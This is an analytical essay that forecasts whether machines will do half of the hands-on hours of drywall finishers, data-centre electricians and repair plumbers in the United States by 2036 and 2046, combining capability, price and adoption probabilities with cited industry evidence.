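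### Forecasts that are still open

The most aggressive forecast still open is from the chief executive of Neura Robotics, a German robot maker. In August 2026 he said that robots would take over every physical task within two to five years, with no exceptions, according to *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task* in Tom's Guide. His company sells robots, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast. "Take" might mean that robots can do a task or that they do most of it. Even on the weaker meaning, he would be wrong if there were a single physical task that robots still could not do in August 2031.

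Nordqvist reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment from 2025 to 2035 to grow by 9 percent for electricians and 7 percent for plumbers, compared with 3.5 percent for the whole economy. This growth would be compatible with robots that could do the work but cost too much, as in Anthropic's forty-year projection, but very hard to reconcile with robots having taken over every physical task by 2031.

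The disagreement should start to resolve well before August 2031. In Anthropic's 2026 ratings, robots could do only about 2 percent of physical work in unpredictable places. If robots are to be able to do every physical task by August 2031, that share would probably have to be many times higher by August 2028, and anybody could repeat the ratings then to check.

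## Three worked forecasts: drywall finisher, data-centre electrician and repair plumber

Robots already sand walls on some American building sites and drill holes in new data centres, but plumbers still repair homes almost entirely by hand. For each of these jobs, the question is:

> Will machines do at least half of the job's hands-on hours in the United States in 2036? And in 2046?

Hands-on hours include finding faults but not driving or paperwork. Each piece of work counts for the hours it took people in 2026, so a robot's speed doesn't affect how much its work counts. Work counts as done by a machine if nobody guided the machine's tool, even if someone set it up and watched. Work that contractors move to a factory counts as machine work only if machines do it there. A time study of randomly chosen jobs in the target year would answer the question.

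### From a base rate to a probability

The base rate is about 2 percent of the remaining physical work a year, the pace in Anthropic's fifty-year record. After *n* years at that rate, robots will have gained 1 − 0.98^*n* of the work that remained at the start, which is 18 percent in ten years and 33 percent in twenty.

That rate is probably too slow now. On Playground's five benchmarks, the share of tasks that robots could not do reliably shrank by about a tenth in a year, then by about a further quarter in three months. Robots may do better on benchmarks than in real jobs, so a reasonable central estimate for real jobs is 8 percent a year, a little below the slower of these rates. Robots would then gain 57 percent of the remaining work by 2036 and 81 percent by 2046.

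These percentages can serve as starting probabilities that robots will be able to do half of a job, if the job's main tasks become possible at about the same time. They still need adjusting for the particular job. A convenient way is to convert the probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), multiply the odds by a factor chosen by judgment for each feature of the job, and convert the result back into a probability.

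| Job | Setting | Materials | Errors that cannot be undone | Capable by 2036 | Capable by 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drywall finisher | × 2 | × 1 | × 2 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Data-centre electrician | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Repair plumber | × 0.5 | × 0.75 | × 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Each combined factor could easily be double or half the correct value, which would put the plumber's 2036 forecast anywhere from 0.11 to 0.33.

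Machines also have to be cheap enough, and contractors have to adopt them, so the forecast is a product:

*probability = capable by the date × cheap enough if capable × adopted if both*

For the electrician in 2036, the central inputs give 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the chance that the technology is cheap enough doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the answer doubles to 0.20. The inputs must be conditional, or the forecaster will count the same doubt several times. Multiplying also compounds caution, so a forecaster who sets each of the three inputs a fifth too low will get about half the right answer.

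### Drywall finisher

Drywall finishers start work once the plasterboard is up in a new office or hospital. They hide the seams and screw heads under tape and a paste called joint compound, then sand the wall smooth. The shares of time below are rough judgments.

| Task | Share of hours | Features that slow machines | Machines now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, mix compound and move equipment | 15% | Irregular environment | Hardly any |
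| Tape seams | 20% | Limp tape, some embodied judgment | Mostly hand tools |
| Coat seams and screws on open walls | 25% | Embodied judgment | Robots in paid use |
| Sand open walls | 15% | Embodied judgment | Robots in paid use |
| Finish corners, edges and tight spots | 15% | Irregular environment, embodied judgment | Robots do some |
| Inspect and touch up | 10% | Improvisation, embodied judgment | Hardly any |

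Robots can therefore already do about 40 percent of the hours, or nearly half if they also do half the corners. If coating and sanding took up slightly more of the time, they could already do half the job.

The newest machine is Origin's OG-1, which applies compound, sands and primes. Origin's chief executive claims that it works three times as fast as a human crew over a full shift, including setup and maintenance (Koetsier, 2026, *This Robot Finishes Drywall 3X Faster Than Humans*). One member of the crew operates it. Origin trained it on simulations and on recordings from building sites and laboratories, and says it can start on an unfamiliar site without retraining.

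Another robot, Okibo's EG7+, covers about 1,000 square feet an hour, according to company figures in Werner's *Okibo launches new construction robot*, but finishing a wall takes more than one pass. Kevin Albert, the chief executive of Canvas, explains in *Construction Robots Boost Quality, Earning Workers' Approval* (2024) that 20,000 square feet of wall takes about 100,000 square feet of work by hand, because finishers go over it repeatedly. Canvas's robot needs only one spraying pass and one sanding pass. If the EG7+ also needed two passes, it would finish those 20,000 square feet in about 40 hours.

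The Canvas robot doesn't need a finisher's feel for a trowel because it sprays a calculated thickness of compound. In Bluebeam's *No Plans?*, Albert says that a crew can produce good work with the robot after four months, compared with four years for trowelling. He also says Canvas started with finishing because it "doesn't touch code" and is "infinitely fixable". This is why the forecast doubles the odds for errors. Mistakes in taping matter more, because the taped seams on a fire-rated wall help to stop a fire. People still tape the seams before the robot starts.

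Independent measurements of the savings are scarce. Performance Contracting Inc., one of the largest American wall and ceiling contractors, reported that Okibo's robots raised sanding productivity to as much as five times the usual level, according to Robotics 24/7's *Construction robotics company Okibo helping build Netflix House project* (2025). One of its finishers sanded a large room with an ordinary power sander and an identical room with the robot. The comparison was close to an ideal experiment, but he described only how tired he was afterwards, not how long the robot took.

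A rough calculation suggests that some contractors could afford a drywall robot. Suppose it costs $70,000 a year, like the building robot in the earlier cost example, and does the work of three finishers with one operator. If each worker, including the operator, costs $50 an hour, the robot saves money once it works more than 700 hours a year. A contractor with several large sites could use it that much, but a small firm might not. Robots would also have to tape and touch up cheaply to do much more than half the work, so 0.6 seems a fair judgment for 2036 and 0.8 for 2046.

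Adoption is more doubtful. In the 2026 BuiltWorlds survey of site robots, no more than 6 percent of contractors reported any use other than layout and scanning. But Walls & Ceilings' *Okibo and PCI Scale Construction Tech with New Robot Fleet* (2026) reports that PCI ordered more robots after a year of trials. The lift manufacturer JLG also bought Canvas in January 2026. ENR's *JLG Acquire Canvas, Maker of Drywall-finishing Robotics Platform* reports that JLG plans to combine Canvas's robot with its lifts, which could introduce the robot to many more contractors.

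*Drywall Robot Begins National Expansion* (Walls & Ceilings, 2022) reports that Canvas began leasing its robot to contractors in 2022, so 2036 is 14 years after paid use began and 2046 is 24. Of the five historical cases with a known adoption lag, machines reached half of the work within 14 years in two (bottles and canning tomatoes) and within 24 years in four. Automation succeeded in all five cases, so the judgments here are 0.35 for 2036 and 0.65 for 2046, somewhat lower than the historical rates of two in five and four in five.

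- 2036: 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.18
- 2046: 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.49

Evidence about price and adoption should move this forecast most. If inspectors accepted robot-taped seams on fire-rated walls next year, capability by 2036 would become almost certain, but the forecast would rise only from 18 to 21 percent. If a large contractor reported in 2030 that robots were finishing a third of its walls at a lower cost than people, reasonable inputs would be 0.9 for price and 0.6 for adoption, which would raise the forecast to 46 percent. The forecast should fall if PCI stops ordering robots or JLG uses the Canvas technology only to make better lifts.

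### Data-centre electrician

Electricians account for 30 to 40 percent of the working hours in building a data centre, according to *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The breakdown of those hours below is again a judgment.

| Task | Share of hours | Features that slow machines | Machines now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark and drill holes for supports | 10% | Few | Robots in paid use |
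| Install hangers, cable trays and conduit | 25% | Crowded spaces, some improvisation | Lifts and hand tools |
| Pull and lay cable | 20% | Limp material, embodied judgment | Winches and pulling machines |
| Place switchgear and other heavy equipment | 15% | Costly errors | Cranes and lifts with operators |
| Connect cables to equipment | 15% | Embodied judgment, costly errors | Hand tools |
| Test and find faults | 10% | Improvisation | Test instruments |
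| Move materials and correct mistakes | 5% | Irregular environment | Hardly any |

Drilling has the best measurements. Hilti's Jaibot drills ceilings at positions it takes from a digital model of the building. In a contractor's trial in Texas, one operator used it to mark and drill 355 of 378 holes in 12 working hours, or one every two minutes (Clark, 2025, *Hilti Jaibot Pilot Summary*). But the robot cannot reach above 16.5 feet, and the trades had to agree on the position of every hole earlier than usual. Contractor's *Building at the Speed of AI* reports that the overhead space in a data centre is fully packed with pipe, conduit and cable tray. Agreeing on hole positions early could be difficult there.

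DeWalt's DALE drills floors instead. It drilled more than 230,000 holes in a year-long trial with 99.97 percent accuracy, according to company figures in Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *DeWalt*, which would mean about 70 inaccurate holes. Construction Executive's *DEWALT Unveils New Drilling Robot Designed for Data Centers* (2026) gives its speed as one small hole every 80 seconds. Fast Company Middle East reports DeWalt's estimate that a hole costs about $20 with a fleet of these robots and $65 with a human crew.

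These results are impressive, but they cover a small part of the job. If robots drilled every hole, they would take over about a tenth of the electricians' hours. To reach half, they would also have to install most of the trays and conduit and pull most of the cable.

Cable is heavy and limp, and it has to go around corners without damage to its insulation. Titan SCD, a British contractor, advertises an automated system that pulls cable along open metal racks at up to 25 metres a minute. That figure excludes the time needed to set up the machine, guide the end into place and tie the cable down, so probably only a small part of the cable work should count as automated.

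The solar robot that the electrical contractor Rosendin developed shows a similar division of labour. The robot lifts the panels onto their racks, and electricians then wire them. EC&M's *How Cobots Are Changing Electrical Job Sites* (2025) reports that two people with the robot install 350 to 400 panels in an eight-hour shift, three times as many as a crew of three or four working by hand, or roughly four to six times as many per person.

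Factories may offer an easier route to automation. DP Electric, an electrical contractor, says it can prefabricate conduit assemblies, junction boxes and whole electrical rooms for data centres. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that factory-built power rooms shorten the mechanical and electrical fitting-out from about 5.5 months to 2.5. Stratus (2026), which sells prefabrication software, reports that 88 percent of data-centre work involves fabrication "in some form". This figure doesn't measure the share of hours, since a project with ready-made hangers could count as much as one with complete electrical rooms.

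Moving the wiring to a factory lets a robot practise the same connection many times, but does not in itself automate the work. If half of the electricians' hours moved to factories, and machines did 70 percent of the work there and 30 percent of the work left on site, machines would do half of the total.

Robots have begun to make electrical connections this way. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a learned system that soldered motors in a factory. Fifty people each picked the two best-looking motors out of six without knowing which ones the robot had soldered. The two robot-soldered motors got 78 percent of the votes, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. All six motors passed the factory's quality check. The test covered very few motors and did not measure how long their joints last, but it supports the view that robots will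 learn factory wiring quickly more strongly than a simulation would.

The setting doubles the odds of automation because data-centre builders repeat the same design and can move work indoors. The need to handle limp cable halves them. A loose connection can start a fire, but electricians can find most bad connections before they switch on the power, so the danger of mistakes reduces the odds only slightly.

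The price input is 0.4 for 2036. Drilling robots already look cheap, but machines for the rest of the work have no track record yet. Higher wages make automation more attractive, and Bontigui and colleagues report that one developer raised pay by 30 percent to attract workers to a site in Texas. The adoption input is 0.5 because a few very large customers could change building methods across much of the industry, but a machine that first worked in 2034 would have little time to spread by 2036.

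- 2036: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10
- 2046: 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.34

Labour records from a power-room factory would be especially informative. If machines were doing a third of the wiring there by 2030, capability by 2036 might rise to 0.8 and price to 0.6, raising the forecast to 24 percent. A robot that pulled and connected power cable on a site for a month unguided would be a similarly good reason to raise it. Meta is already testing robots that handle network connections in working data centres, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. Success there would matter less because network plugs are light and designed to fit easily. A collapse in data-centre construction would reduce the return on special machines, and halving the adoption input would lower the forecast to 5 percent.

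### Repair plumber

A repair plumber's day varies so much that these shares are the least certain of the three sets.

| Task | Share of hours | Features that slow machines | Machines now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fault and question the customer | 20% | Irregular environment, improvisation, embodied judgment | Cameras that a plumber pushes through the pipe |
| Shut off the water and get to the pipe | 10% | Irregular environment, costly errors | Hand tools |
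| Clear blocked drains | 20% | Irregular environment, embodied judgment | Powered augers that a plumber feeds |
| Free, cut and remove old parts | 15% | All except limp material | Hand and power tools |
| Fit new pipes, valves, toilets and heaters | 20% | Irregular environment, embodied judgment, costly errors | Hand and power tools |
| Test for leaks | 5% | Costly errors | Pressure gauges |
| Clean up and explain the repair | 10% | Irregular environment | Hardly any |

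Machines that inspect pipes are the closest thing to a plumbing robot in regular use. EC&M mentions that ULC Technologies, which helped develop Rosendin's solar robot, also makes robots that inspect live gas mains from the inside, but it gives no output figures for them. A utility's main is a long pipe of known size, while a house drain is narrow and turns sharply. In homes, plumbers usually push a camera in on a flexible rod and interpret the picture themselves. A program could take over much of the interpretation, but under the question's rule the work would still count as the plumber's if the plumber guided the camera.

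Robots could take over half of a repair plumber's hours without doing every task, because clearing drains, getting to the pipe, fitting new parts and testing them make up 55 percent of those hours. But fitting a new valve usually requires removing the old one first, so a robot that could not free a seized fitting could not do some of the later tasks either. Drain clearing depends less on other tasks and might be the first repair a robot could do from start to finish.

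The odds of automating repair plumbing halve because homes are irregular environments, where robots can still do very little. They fall a little further because plumbers work with corroded metal, and halve again because some failed repairs would flood the house.

The price input is 0.3 for 2036, because a robot that has to travel with a plumber would seldom pay for itself. Driverless vans could change that by letting the robot travel alone or letting the plumber supervise several jobs from an office. The adoption input is 0.2, because licensing, insurance and customers' willingness to let a robot work on their pipes would all have to change within a few years.

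- 2036: 0.20 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012
- 2046: 0.45 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.09

If driverless vans doubled the price input, the 2036 forecast would rise only to 2.4 percent. A robot that completed 1,000 ordinary repairs in homes it had never entered, with an inspection for leaks six months later, would be stronger evidence for raising the forecast. If an insurer covered such a robot without a plumber in the house, that would also justify a higher adoption input. If robots trained on thousands of recorded repairs, including torque measurements, still broke old pipes much more often than plumbers do, that would be a reason to lower the capability input, even if they did well on new pipe.

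### Fast robot learning or durable tacit knowledge

Someone who expects robots to learn quickly might raise the rate from 8 percent a year to 20 percent, which is closer to the recent jump in benchmark scores, and would probably also expect cheap general-purpose robots and quicker adoption. Someone who thinks tacit knowledge will remain hard to automate might use the historical rate of 2 percent and expect robots to need expensive human help for decades. For drywall, the historical rate gives a capability of 0.47 in 2036, which is hard to defend when machines can already do nearly half of the hours, so the table uses 0.7.

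Each cell multiplies capability, price and adoption, in that order. In the weighted forecast, the central view counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, and these weights are also a judgment.

| Job and year | Durable tacit knowledge | Central | Fast robot learning | Weighted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drywall, 2036 | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 7% | 18% | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 46% | 22% |
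| Drywall, 2046 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24% | 49% | 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 85% | 52% |
| Electrician, 2036 | 0.15 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2% | 10% | 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 31% | 13% |
| Electrician, 2046 | 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 8% | 34% | 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 79% | 39% |
| Plumber, 2036 | 0.04 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1% | 1% | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12% | 4% |
| Plumber, 2046 | 0.09 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1% | 9% | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 53% | 18% |

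The weighted forecast for repair plumbing in 2046 is twice the central one because it includes the possibility that robots learn quickly, in which case all three inputs are likely to be high together. The central forecast uses only a single set of mid-range inputs.

The two believers' main disagreement also varies by trade. For plumbing in 2046, their capability inputs differ by a factor of more than ten, while their price and adoption inputs differ by a factor of less than three, so a trial on old fittings could settle much of their disagreement. For drywall, they nearly agree on capability and differ most on adoption, so they would learn more from contractors' order books than from another demonstration.
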